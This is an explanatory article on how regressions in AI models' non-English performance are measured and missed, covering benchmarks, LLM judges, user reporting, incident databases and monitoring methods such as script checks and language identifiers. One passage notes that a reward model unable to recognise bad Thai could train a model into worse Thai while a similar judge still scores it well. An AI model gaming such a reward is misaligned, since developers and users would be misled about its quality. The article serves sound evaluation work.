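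OpenAI included the GPT-5.2 language table in its baseline evaluations. The corresponding chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no such table, and neither do the safety, health and bias chapters of the GPT-5.5 Instant card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists results in nine areas, from computer use to abstract reasoning, but no multilingual test. Readers therefore can't track the small Indonesian drop from GPT-5.2 into these later releases.

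Anthropic first included tests of multilingual ability in the system card for Sonnet 4.6, measuring the gap between English and several languages with little training text. Anthropic says another of its cards has results on Global-MMLU and on MILU, a test for Indian languages. It updated its documentation more slowly. One version of the support page had sample code that used Opus 4.8 but listed scores only for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

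Neither company's main language table shows a non-English language falling while English accuracy held or rose, because OpenAI's omits English and Anthropic's gives each language's score as a fraction of the English score. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 figures on reply language, where English rose by 1 point and German fell by 28, come from outside researchers who listed English in its own row alongside the other languages.

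### What a translated exam leaves out

To pass a multiple-choice exam in Korean, a model has to understand Korean but write almost none. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test that required no written Korean at all. OpenAI translated the questions but kept the word "Answer" and the letters A to D in English, then took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. GPT-4 could have scored well even if it had been unable to write a sentence in Korean.

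Newer versions of the exam let the model reason before it answers, so a model that can no longer follow a Korean argument would lose points. Most of the faults in the incident reports would still get through:

- A stray 咖啡 in the reasoning costs nothing if the final letter is right.
- The letter B is one byte, so a decoder that breaks Korean syllables leaves it intact.
- A whole reply in English can pass if the marker looks only for the option. OpenAI's older method, which searched for the word "Answer" in the user's language, might have failed some of these replies by accident.

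Test scores also don't measure tone. A café's chatbot should answer a customer who orders with 커피 주세요 ("Coffee, please") in polite Korean, such as 네, 드릴게요 ("Yes, I'll bring it"). The casual 응, 줄게 means much the same but suits a close friend. An update that made the model use the casual form would annoy customers without changing any of its exam answers.

Open-ended behaviour can differ by language in other ways. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarizes research by Anthropic in which Claude was warmer in Hindi, more challenging in Russian and English, and briefer in Arabic. In Indonesian it tended to carry out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. These differences are not regressions, but an update could create or widen them. Fable 5.2's Indonesian exam score is 99.4% of its English one, but that doesn't show whether the model admits when it is unsure.

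**Errors in translation.** OpenAI translated the GPT-4 exam with a machine translation service and acknowledged that this sometimes lost "subtle information", which could lower scores. It also noted that names left in English could make a question easier. OpenAI's later exam uses a different translation, which OpenAI says was done by professional human translators, but a recent comparison of benchmarks lists it as machine-translated.

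As with the safety tests, bad translations do less harm in a before-and-after comparison, but they still make the test less sensitive. If a tenth of the Thai questions make no sense, the model can only guess at them both before and after the update, so a 20-point fall on the other questions lowers the overall score by only 18 points.

### Exams written in the language

A translated test also covers only the topics in the original. MMLU is an American test, so its Korean version may include questions about American law. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 untranslated questions in 91 languages from school exams, professional certification exams and licensing tests such as those for driving. About 78% had not appeared in a public test set before. They sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on a particular place.

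| Type of question | Example | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Answer varies by country | Voting age | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Widely documented fact about a place | Major historical event | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | Traditional instrument | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| All questions | – | 77.5 | 74.5 |

The two models' overall scores are 3 points apart, but their scores are almost equal on rules that vary by country and 5.5 points apart on local facts. The test ran GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, so the table is not a fair comparison of the companies. The four commercial models in the study were on average 14.5 points less accurate on local facts than on widely documented ones, and every model in the study did worse on local facts. A test built from famous events could therefore miss the harm if an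 update damaged local knowledge.

Even a score for one language is an average. Ten of the 91 languages in INCLUDE-2.0 have questions from more than one country, and the correct answer to a question in Spanish about speed limits depends on where the driver is. INCLUDE-2.0 therefore has 127 combinations of language and country.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 translate each question into English, so every model answered it twice. Each pair of answers has four possible outcomes: right in both languages, right only in English, right only in the original, or wrong in both. They used the outcomes to separate weak language skills from missing knowledge in a single model, but the method would also suit a regression test. If a Thai question moves from "right in both" to "right only in English" after an update, the model still has the fact but has become worse at handling Thai. If it moves to "wrong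 in both", the model may have lost the fact.

Testing models on both the original questions and their English translations gives some idea of how much translation matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7% on the originals and 71.2% on the translations. Its score fell most on questions about local facts, from 75.2% to 63.3%, as one would expect if it learned those facts from text in the local language. But it also lost 5.6 points on questions whose answers are the same everywhere. Translation errors could be the reason, or its training data may have included some of the original exams. Claude Opus 4.7 lost only one point on those questions, which makes widespread translation errors less likely.

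The study includes two successive Alibaba models, Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Their average scores in the original languages are nearly the same, 58.6% and 58.3%, but the newer model unusually did worse on the English versions, by 2.9 points. However, the newer model is smaller, and an average over 91 languages could hide large changes in individual languages.

Models answer these exams with a letter too, so the scores don't measure how well they write. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer may partly reflect trouble following the format. Weak models' scores also have little room to fall. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.5% on local facts, and guessing would get 25%.

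### When a model marks the answers

A test of open-ended writing needs someone to judge the replies. Developers usually give this work to another model, since employing readers of 91 languages for every release would be slow and expensive. A judge that is less reliable in Thai than in English makes Thai regressions look smaller:

measured change = true change × (share of good replies the judge passes − share of bad replies it passes).

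Suppose the judge passes 95% of good English replies and 10% of bad ones. If the true share of good replies falls by 20 points, the measured score falls by 17. Suppose that in Thai the judge passes 80% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, perhaps because it can't tell stiff Thai from natural Thai. The same true fall then lowers the measured score by 8 points. In the invented test at the start of this section, where Thai has a weight of 2%, the aggregate would fall by 0.16 points.

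Comparing scores from before and after an update assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes both times. If the new model writes in a style the judge dislikes, the score can drop with no change in quality. OpenAI had a version of this problem when GPT-5.2 Instant scored 87.8% on a test of resistance to attacks, down from 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI found that some of the errors were the judge's and the rest appeared to be a real regression. Separating the two required someone to read the replies, which is easier when the staff know the language.

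Raw agreement with human raters is a flattering way to measure a judge, because two raters who choose at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

When people and GPT-5.5 independently sorted a sample of INCLUDE-2.0 questions into the four types, they agreed on 76.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.676. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 26%. The researchers call the result substantial, and it is good enough for sorting exam questions, but it does not show that GPT-5.5 can do the harder task of judging whether a Thai reply is natural or polite. A single kappa can also combine close agreement in Spanish with poor agreement in Yoruba, so a judge needs a separate kappa for each language. The joint government exercise on safety found that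 the reliability of its automated judge varied by language.

Training also uses judges. A reward model is a judge whose scores steer the model towards some replies and away from others. If the reward model can't recognise bad Thai, training may make the model's Thai worse, and a test that uses a similar judge will then give the result a good score.

### The case for testing mostly in English

A developer can defend weighting a test toward English. If 90% of requests are in English, an aggregate score from 90% English prompts is a reasonable estimate of how well the product serves its average request. Translation is also expensive. Translating a 14,000-question exam into 14 languages produces almost 200,000 questions, and they cost more to run in languages that need more tokens. OpenAI cut the worked examples in its 2023 prompts from five to three for that reason.

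Skills usually carry over between languages. A model that gets better at chemistry in English usually gets better at chemistry in Korean, because it uses much of the same network for both. The exam scores support this for the best models. Fable 5.2 scores at least 99.2% of its English result in every language Anthropic lists except Yoruba. Scores also rose in every language from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, which is consistent with shared skills.

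However, those exams mostly measure understanding and knowledge, the skills most likely to carry over between languages. The ability to write in the right language is less likely to carry over. Successive stages of training greatly increased the stray letters in Qwen's replies to Korean questions but hardly affected its replies to English ones. Knowledge and reasoning don't always carry over either. Compressing one Cohere model to 4 bits lowered its mathematics score far more in Chinese than in English, and reducing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort lowered its score twice as much in Bengali as in German. An English test would have given little warning of the Korean and Chinese problems.

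Cost is a better argument against running a full exam in every language than against running even a small test. The 200 Thai prompts in the invented example were enough to expose a 20-point drop, but they would miss a drop of two or three points, which takes thousands of prompts to detect reliably.

A regression in Thai can be found by comparing the model's scores on the same Thai test before and after an update, so it matters less that a Thai driving test may be harder than a Korean one.

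## How problems reported by users reach developers

A developer that tests mostly in English depends on users to report when its system gets worse in another language. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages among users. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023, and each had at least a million active users in June 2026.

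OpenAI counted each adult user under the language in which they wrote the most messages, so its figure can differ from the share of messages in each language. If 45 of 100 users write in English and send 15 messages a week each, while the other 55 send 10 each, English speakers are a minority but 55% of the messages are in English. The figure also covers only individual plans. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a related dataset, leaves out company accounts and Codex, and OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Many of the known faults appeared in coding tools, whose users may write in English more often.

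Complaints reach developers through rating buttons, support desks, company forums, code repositories, social media and employees who use the product themselves. Most of these channels favour people who write English. The forum threads and bug reports described in earlier sections, about broken Korean, Turkish and Russian text, have English titles. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in spring 2026, users discussed it on Hacker News, Reddit and GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Discussion on all three sites is mostly in English.

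Few people report bad replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%). At that rate, a fault that spoiled 500 Thai replies a day would draw about three ratings a day. The real number might be higher, since people may rate bad replies more often than ordinary ones, but a thumbs down doesn't show what went wrong.

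The same researchers tried inferring users' satisfaction from their next messages. This worked for about 67% of conversations, whereas users had rated something in only 2%. The method would help Thai speakers only if the program that classifies a message's tone works in Thai.

*Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 people about the feedback features in ChatGPT. About 78 of them explained why they had not sent feedback: 27 did not know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and seven were unsure how to do it. The published figures don't compare languages, so they can't show whether a Thai speaker is less likely than an English speaker to report the same fault.

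### One Korean user's complaint

ChatGPT Pulse sends users a daily update. In spring 2026, the forum user regpath complained in *Is there an official OpenAI policy for inconsistent Pulse language output* that these updates, normally in Korean, sometimes came in English.

Several things have to happen before such a complaint leads to a repair. The user has to notice the fault, blame the product and not their own settings, find somewhere to report it, and describe it clearly. Staff then have to reproduce it. The share of faults that get through is

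share reproduced = (noticed) × (blamed on the product) × (reported) × (understood) × (reproduced),

where each factor is the share of faults that pass that step after passing the ones before. If English speakers' faults have a 60% chance at each of the five steps, 7.8% get through. If Korean speakers' faults have a 40% chance, only 1.0% do. These percentages are invented, but a moderate disadvantage at every step can clearly add up to a large one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar series of filters for public databases of AI incidents, and also warn that the biases multiply.

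regpath easily noticed the fault because an English update looks nothing like a Korean one. Stiffer or vaguer Korean would have been much harder to spot.

The account, computer and phone were set to Korean, and regpath wrote about 99% of questions in Korean, including those about English documents. The first forum reply still suggested that "device settings, app language, and context" could affect the language of the answers. It added that a fault would normally count as a problem with the system if staff could reproduce it across users.

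In response, regpath posted a log that began on 21 March. The update had come in English on 24 March and on 3, 11, 13, 14 and 15 April. If the log ended on 15 April, that is six days out of 26. Four of the six were among the last five days, so the fault may have been getting more frequent. But regpath may have written the post because of a bad week, which would make the end of the log look worse than usual. Without a record from before 21 March, it is unclear whether the fault was a regression.

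The complaint was long, precise and in fluent English. Many Korean speakers could not have written it, and some faults are difficult to explain in English. In the café example, the casual 줄게 and the polite 드릴게요 could both be translated as "I'll bring it".

Reproducing the fault would also have been difficult. Between 21 March and 10 April, only two of the 21 updates were in English. If the fault struck a test account at random at the same rate, the chance of seeing nothing wrong for a whole week would be

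(19/21)⁷ ≈ 0.50.

A tester who did receive the English update could still miss the fault, because the text was ordinary English and was wrong only for an account set to Korean.

The person replying on the forum, who could see that regpath had a support ticket, eventually agreed that the settings did not seem to be the cause and called the dates especially helpful. OpenAI had asked for more detail, but regpath refused to give the app version. The fault had lasted through several updates, and regpath suspected OpenAI of trying to narrow it to one version and one device. A version number can help engineers find a cause, but regpath was paying $220 a month and was understandably tired of the questions. The thread does not mention a cause or a fix.

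### Faults that staff did not see

Employees who use a product every day could, in principle, find its faults before anyone complains. That did not work well for Claude Code in March and April 2026, even though language does not seem to have been an obstacle. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen.
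- On 26 March, it changed the software to delete Claude's old reasoning once if a user had been away for over an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made its programming worse.

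Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its staff initially could not reproduce the faults in their own use or in tests. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

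InfoQ concludes that Anthropic's tests and staff failed to catch any of the three problems, which is a little unfair in the case of reasoning effort. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company decided that the extra speed was worth it, and users disagreed. For the word limits, several weeks of testing found no regression, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

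Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback through the product or posted examples that it could reproduce. Some outside evidence was unusually detailed. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to study it first. Someone who notices that Claude's Korean is less natural than it was last month is unlikely to have such detailed evidence.

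The postmortem has no figures by language, but at least two of the changes could have affected languages differently. Less reasoning effort hurt gpt-oss-120b more in Bengali than in German, and a 100-word limit is ambiguous in languages written without spaces between words, such as Thai and Chinese. Staff who used Claude Code only in English could not have noticed either effect.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that the public gets. This should help them catch bugs that don't appear in internal versions, but they will notice a regression in Thai only if some of them use the model in Thai.

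### What incident databases leave out

Two of the best-known public databases of AI incidents are likely to miss most regressions in languages other than English. One is the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports. The other is a monitor that collects news articles automatically, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

Until 2022, every report in the AI Incident Database was in English. *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine, although its website would at first be available only in English and Spanish. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the reports still came "almost exclusively" from English-language media.

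One likely reason is that the database depends on what a small group of people read. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%). Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some use translation software to search for incidents in other languages.

The OECD monitor relies on a news service rather than volunteers. The service processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which covers the method used before November 2024, describes these as English articles. The page on the current method does not specify a language. It says that when several articles cover an event, the monitor considers how each outlet ranks in its own country. This can improve the description of a Korean incident,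 but only if the news service has already found an article about it.

Researchers who use these databases acknowledge the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, uses both databases and a third, and notes that all three rely mainly on reporting in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. Both papers list this as a limitation, but neither estimates how many incidents in other languages are missing.

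Most of the faults discussed here are too minor for AI incident databases, so better translation would not add many of them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave out degraded performance and ordinary inconvenience unless there is evidence of meaningful further effects. A Pulse update in English would not qualify, whatever language the complaint was in, but a Korean reply that led a patient to take the wrong dose probably would. The OECD also requires actual or plausible harm, such as injury or a violation of rights. The databases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model gets worse in Korean.

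Raw counts of complaints would be hard to interpret even without these exclusions. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such counts mix the amount of use, the rate of harm and the tendency to report it. Applied to complaints about a chatbot,

complaints = users × faults per user × share of faults reported.

If 10 million English speakers send 1,000 complaints and a million Thai speakers send 20, Thai speakers complain one-fifth as often per person, perhaps because they encounter fewer faults or perhaps because they report fewer of them. Comparing complaints in the same language before and after an update avoids part of this problem. If Thai complaints tripled after an update while the number of Thai users and their reporting habits stayed the same, the number of faults would have tripled too.

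### How long the known faults lasted

The table gives the dates of the main faults described so far, where users or developers have published them. The last column shows whether someone who reads only English could recognise the fault.

| Fault | Began | First public report | Acknowledged | Fixed | Visible to an English reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense from ChatGPT | 20 Feb 2024 | 20 Feb 2024 | 20 Feb 2024 | 21 Feb 2024 | Yes |
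| Thai and Chinese characters from Claude | 25 Aug 2025 | Unclear | 17 Sept 2025 | 2 Sept 2025 | Yes |
| 极 from DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 or earlier | Soon after release in Aug 2025 | Sept 2025, in general terms | Reduced in Sept 2025 | Yes |
| Language switches in Codex | Not published | Autumn 2025 | 31 Oct 2025 | Due within days | Yes |
| Lottery phrases from OpenAI models | By 20 Feb 2026 | 2026 | Support staff asked for details | None announced | Yes |
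| Weaker work from Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Early March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 7 to 20 April 2026 | Yes |
| Pulse updates in English | By 24 March 2026 | Spring 2026 | Undated forum reply | None in the thread | Only with the account's settings |
| Broken Korean in Cursor | April 2026 | April 2026 | Undated staff reply | Incomplete | Only in non-English text |
| "I will catch you steadily" | Unknown | By about 1 April 2026 | April 2026 | Unknown | No |

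InfoQ reports that Claude users began to complain in August and early September 2025, but about poor quality in general, so it is unclear when anyone first mentioned a stray Thai character. The rollback on 2 September ended the fault. Anthropic wrote in its status log on 12 September that it had identified the causes of the complaints, and it published the full explanation on 17 September.

Only three cases have definite start and end dates, and an English reader could see the faults in all three. ChatGPT produced nonsense for less than a day, according to OpenAI, and Gizmodo reports that users were posting screenshots of it that evening. Stray characters appeared in Claude's responses for eight days. In Claude Code, the word limits lasted four days, the deletion bug 15 days and the lower reasoning effort 34 days. The three cases where the fault is difficult or impossible to see in English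 text have no confirmed end date.

The table can't prove that people who use other languages wait longer for repairs. Its main flaw is that it is unlikely to include a fault nobody reported in English. Suppose ten faults affect only Korean. A user reports one of them in English and the developer fixes it in three days, while the other nine last for months unnoticed. The table would show a three-day wait for Korean. It could also overstate the wait, if only the longest-lasting faults draw enough complaints for outsiders to hear of them. Developers are also more likely to publish exact dates for large failures than for small ones.

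Even faults reported in English may not get a quick response. Some Claude Code users, who could complain in English and supply detailed logs, told Fortune that Anthropic's first response had made them feel "gaslit", according to InfoQ. By contrast, Cursor staff confirmed the fault when users reported broken Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

Some complaints also reach a developer without going through an English forum. Wilkins describes how Chinese users mocked ChatGPT's promise to "catch you steadily" by drawing the chatbot as a giant airbag waiting to break someone's fall. *ChatGPT Has 'Goblin' Mania in the US* reports that Zeng Fanyu's parody was an April Fools' project. OpenAI published its own joke picture the same month.

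OpenAI had therefore heard about a fault that people who read only English could not have noticed. Hearing about it was not enough to fix it, since the joke in the picture is that the new image model has learned the phrase yet again. Chinese has advantages that most languages lack, including a huge number of speakers online and some on OpenAI's research staff, such as Boyuan Chen, who depicted himself in the picture. At least a million people were actively using ChatGPT in Kazakh in June 2026, but a joke about ChatGPT's Kazakh is much less likely to reach someone at OpenAI who understands it.

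## Methods for monitoring model quality in every language

Users may take a long time to report that a model's Kazakh has got worse, so the developer has to look for such faults itself. No single method finds them all. A simple program can count the replacement characters (�) that a broken decoder leaves in text, but it can't tell that a chatbot has stopped being polite in Korean.

| Method | Can find | Tends to miss |
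|---|---|---|
| Script check | The Chinese word 咖啡 in a Korean reply | English words in a German reply |
| Language identification | An English reply to a Korean user | One stray word in a long reply |
| Encoding round trip | Replacement signs and mojibake | Wrong words chosen by the model |
| Fixed prompts, old version against new | Lower accuracy in Bengali | Faults that arise only in live use |
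| Refusal rates by language | More refusals of harmless Hindi requests | Worse answers to requests the model accepts |
| Review by native speakers | Rude or unnatural Korean | A fault in one reply out of a thousand |

### Checking characters and bytes

A script check looks up the Unicode range of every character and reports any script that does not belong in the reply. Anthropic added such a test after Thai letters appeared in Claude's English replies in 2025. *Are you speaking my languages?* (Kim, Joshi et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of speech-to-text, recommends looking for an unexpected script rather than an unexpected language. The check is fast, and it finds the errors that bother users most, since a French speaker can often guess what a stray Italian word means but not an Arabic one.

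One check marks a transcript as faulty if it contains even one character outside the set allowed for the speaker's languages. "Danke schön" passes as German, but "Danke sçhön" fails because of the ç. The letters a to z are always allowed, since "Netflix 신작" ("new release on Netflix") is ordinary Korean. The check clearly detected the effect of changing only the model's instructions. When the instructions correctly mentioned Korean, 0.4% of Korean transcripts were faulty, compared with 3.5% when they mentioned Japanese instead.

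Script checks are much weaker when two languages share a script, and 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages use the Latin one. Kim and colleagues give the example of a bug that drops every German umlaut, which would turn *schön* ("beautiful") into *schon* ("already") while the fault rate stayed at zero. Developers can partly cover this gap by also running a daily count of expected characters, which will show if ä, ö and ü vanish from German replies after an update.

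An encoding round trip tests the software instead of the model. An engineer sends known text through every step that handles it and checks that

text received = text sent.

The test text for a streaming decoder should include characters that take one, two, three and four bytes in UTF-8, such as A, ö, 피 and an emoji. Feeding the decoder one byte at a time covers every place where a stream could split a character. The test can replay recorded tokens, so it needs no model and very little compute. For a coding agent, the test should also write the text to a file and read it back, on Windows as well as other systems.

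A program can also look for mojibake in live replies by trying to undo it. Converting the 谋 in *bagaj谋* back into its GBK bytes and reading them as UTF-8 restores the Turkish word *bagajı*. This fails on 咖啡, whose GBK bytes are not valid UTF-8, so that word is more likely to be the model's own mistake.

When a token contains only part of a character, Zhang and colleagues work out its script from the characters that its bytes could begin. The bytes ED 94, for example, can only begin one of 64 Korean syllables. An engineer with the original tokens could therefore tell that a diamond (�) had replaced a Korean syllable, even without knowing which one.

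### False alarms in a million replies

Most foreign characters in English replies are there for a good reason, such as a translation or a language lesson. In this invented example, a developer checks a million English replies. Of these, 20,000 rightly contain another script and 500 are corrupted. A bare script check flags all 20,500. The share of alarms that are real is called precision:

precision = (corrupted replies flagged) / (all replies flagged) = 500 / 20,500 ≈ 2.4%.

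Someone reading the flagged replies would go through about 41 for each real fault.

The developer can reduce false alarms by also checking the prompt. The program ignores a script if the user's message contains it or names a language that uses it, as in "How do I say coffee in Korean?" Suppose this rule clears 19,000 of the 20,000 proper replies but also misses 10 corrupted ones, such as a reply about Korean grammar with a stray Korean word in it. The remaining false alarms would be replies like one about Tolstoy that gives a book's Russian title.

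The next step is to compare the number of alarms across servers. If ten equal groups of servers handled the replies and the fault affected only one, each healthy group would produce about 100 alarms and the faulty one 590.

| Check | Corrupted replies flagged | Proper replies flagged | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other script | 500 | 20,000 | 2.4 |
| Scripts the prompt does not call for | 490 | 1,000 | 33 |
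| The same, in the faulty group only | 490 | 100 | 83 |

Chance typically moves a count by about its square root, so a healthy group expected to have 100 alarms might have 90 or 110, but not 590. A developer who sees 590 can tell that something is wrong before anyone reads a reply.

Here even the bare check would have revealed the faulty group, with 2,500 alarms against 2,000. It would miss a fault a tenth as large. The faulty group would then have 2,050 alarms, and chance alone moves a count of 2,000 by about 45. With the prompt check, this smaller fault would produce 149 alarms against 100, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

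If a fault reaches every server at once, the developer has to compare versions instead. The easiest way is to give each update to a small share of users first and count alarms for the old and new versions over the same hours.

Monitoring live conversations in many languages also requires working out which language each user expects. Kim and colleagues suggest using language settings and past conversations, but both can mislead. If someone whose settings include French and Spanish speaks French and gets Spanish text, the program won't flag it. Someone with English-only settings who mixes in Hindi will set off a false alarm. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch for relative changes in flagged cases instead of aiming for zero.

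### How accurately programs identify a language

Telling English from German takes a language identifier, a program trained to recognise languages from words and fragments of words. Many use a design called FastText, which gives every word a score for each language and averages the scores:

probability of a language ∝ exp(average score of the words for that language).

The averaging makes it easy to miss a few words in the wrong language. Suppose a reply has 35 German words, which each score 5 for German and 0 for English, and 5 English words with the opposite scores. The averages are 4.4 for German and 0.6 for English, so the program gives German a probability of 98%.

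Running a language identifier on short pieces of the reply would detect the English words, but identifiers are less reliable on short text. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) tested a simple identifier, based on how often each letter occurs, in six languages. It was right 84.0% of the time on texts under 50 characters, 95.6% on those of 50 to 150, and 100% on longer ones. On the shortest texts, accuracy ranged from 78% for Dutch to 100% for Turkish.

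Language identification is less reliable for single words than for whole sentences. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) examined GlotLID, a FastText identifier that covers about 2,000 languages. On average, GlotLID gave the correct language a probability of 0.98 for a whole sentence but only 0.31 for a single word. It also labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

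The type of text matters as well as its length. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of texts in a language that the program labels correctly):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives GlotLID's F1 scores, averaged over languages. The last row comes from *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), for which native speakers labeled web text in 109 languages. The other rows come from *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025).

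| Text | All languages in the test | Languages GlotLID covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professionally translated sentences | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Children's stories | 90.3 | 95.4 |
| Translations into less common languages | 64.6 | 87.1 |
| Tweets | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Lines from web pages | 60.4 | 68.6 |

Much of the low score for less common languages comes from languages that GlotLID doesn't cover. Even in languages it covers, the language of tweets and web pages is hard to identify. A chatbot's replies are usually tidier than tweets, but users' messages and complaints often are not.

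Scores are also lower for languages with little training text. On children's stories, GlotLID averaged 97.2 for the languages with the most data and 62.5 for those with the least, although the lower figure is based on only 99 texts.

A large model is not an easy substitute for GlotLID. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GlotLID on a smaller sample. GPT-5 scored slightly lower on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) and much lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). It also needed far more computing power.

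Most language identifiers choose one language per text, so they can't fully describe a sentence that mixes two. Ojo and colleagues took each identifier's two most likely languages for such sentences and counted how often both were right. The highest rate for any language pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. One identifier, GlotLID, got none of the Chinese–English sentences right.

Radoła and colleagues did better by assigning each word to a language and searching for the assignment with the highest total:

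total = (weighted sum of word scores) / (number of words) − penalty × (number of languages).

The penalty keeps the program from adding a language because of one ambiguous word. The test covered ten languages in Latin script, with Hindi and Nepali spelled in Latin letters. An answer counted as right only if it named exactly the correct languages.

| Method | Mixed sentences right (%) | Single-language sentences right (%) |
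|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, one language per sentence | 0 | 97 |
| New method, balanced | 54 | 88 |
| New method, tuned for mixed sentences | 67 | 4 |

Even the balanced version would mislabel about 1,200 of 10,000 ordinary single-language sentences, mostly by adding a language that isn't there. It is also slow, taking 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer. At that rate, ten million sentences would take 36 days. A developer could still use it on a sample, or on replies that a faster check has already flagged.

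As with bad translations, identification errors do less harm in a before-and-after comparison, provided the program makes the same ones both times.

### Rerunning the same prompts after every change

The most direct test for a regression is to run a fixed set of prompts on the old and new versions. Researchers used this method to find that Llama 3 answered German prompts in German less often than Llama 2 had. For each language, the developer should record accuracy, reply language, token count and response time. The developer can check reply language with measures like those in the Language Confusion Benchmark.

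Models choose tokens partly at random, so some answers change between runs of the same model. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change by chance. Suppose two runs on 200 Thai prompts differ on 12, with six answers going from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. With the new version, 30 answers go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives *z* = (30 − 8) / √38 ≈ 3.6, so the regression is probably real.

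Testing more languages produces more false alarms, so the threshold for flagging a decline should be stricter than the usual 2 standard errors. With 50 unchanged languages, the chance that at least one appears to have got worse is 68% at a threshold of 2 but only about 7% at 3. A second run with new prompts can then confirm or dismiss the alarm. New prompts also guard against misleading scores from a model that has, in effect, been tuned to the original test.

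Test prompts need to resemble real use. The lottery phrases in OpenAI's models mostly appeared at tool calls, and one user saw DeepSeek's stray 极 only with very long prompts. Short questions would have missed both. The test should also run on the same servers and settings that customers use. Anthropic's staff didn't see the Claude Code deletion bug because an internal experiment hid it.

**Refusal rates.** Refusals of harmless requests are rare, so measuring them takes many more prompts. Hindi refusals rose from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, but a tester with 200 prompts would expect about 0.3 refusals before the update and 1.9 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 prompts, the tester would expect about 7 and 47. Each language also needs a set of harmful requests to measure how often the model wrongly answers them, since neither error rate is enough by itself.

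**Finding the cause.** When a test fails, developers with access to the model's internal states can examine them for the cause. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team examined a reply to an English prompt that contained stray Chinese, and traced the Chinese to the model's internal feature for that language. No such feature would explain text that a decoder damaged after the model wrote it, so this method could help separate problems in the model from problems in the software.

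### What only people catch

Some regressions leave the text in the right script and language, and the facts may be right too. A script check and a language identifier will pass a Korean chatbot that has become too casual with customers, but a Korean speaker would notice at once. People also need to judge whether "I will catch you steadily" suits the conversation, whether a joke is offensive, and whether advice fits local customs. An automated judge can help sort replies, but only after people have checked its accuracy in that language.

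Reviewers should compare replies from the old and new models side by side without knowing which is which. Reading replies that a program has flagged is also a better use of their time than reading random ones, because someone who reads 100 random replies has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a thousand.

Reviewers can be hard to find. To build CommonLID, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues worked with more than 80 people, many recruited through regional research groups, and offered authorship to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents. For many languages they found only one volunteer, so just 12.9% of the labelled lines had more than one annotator.

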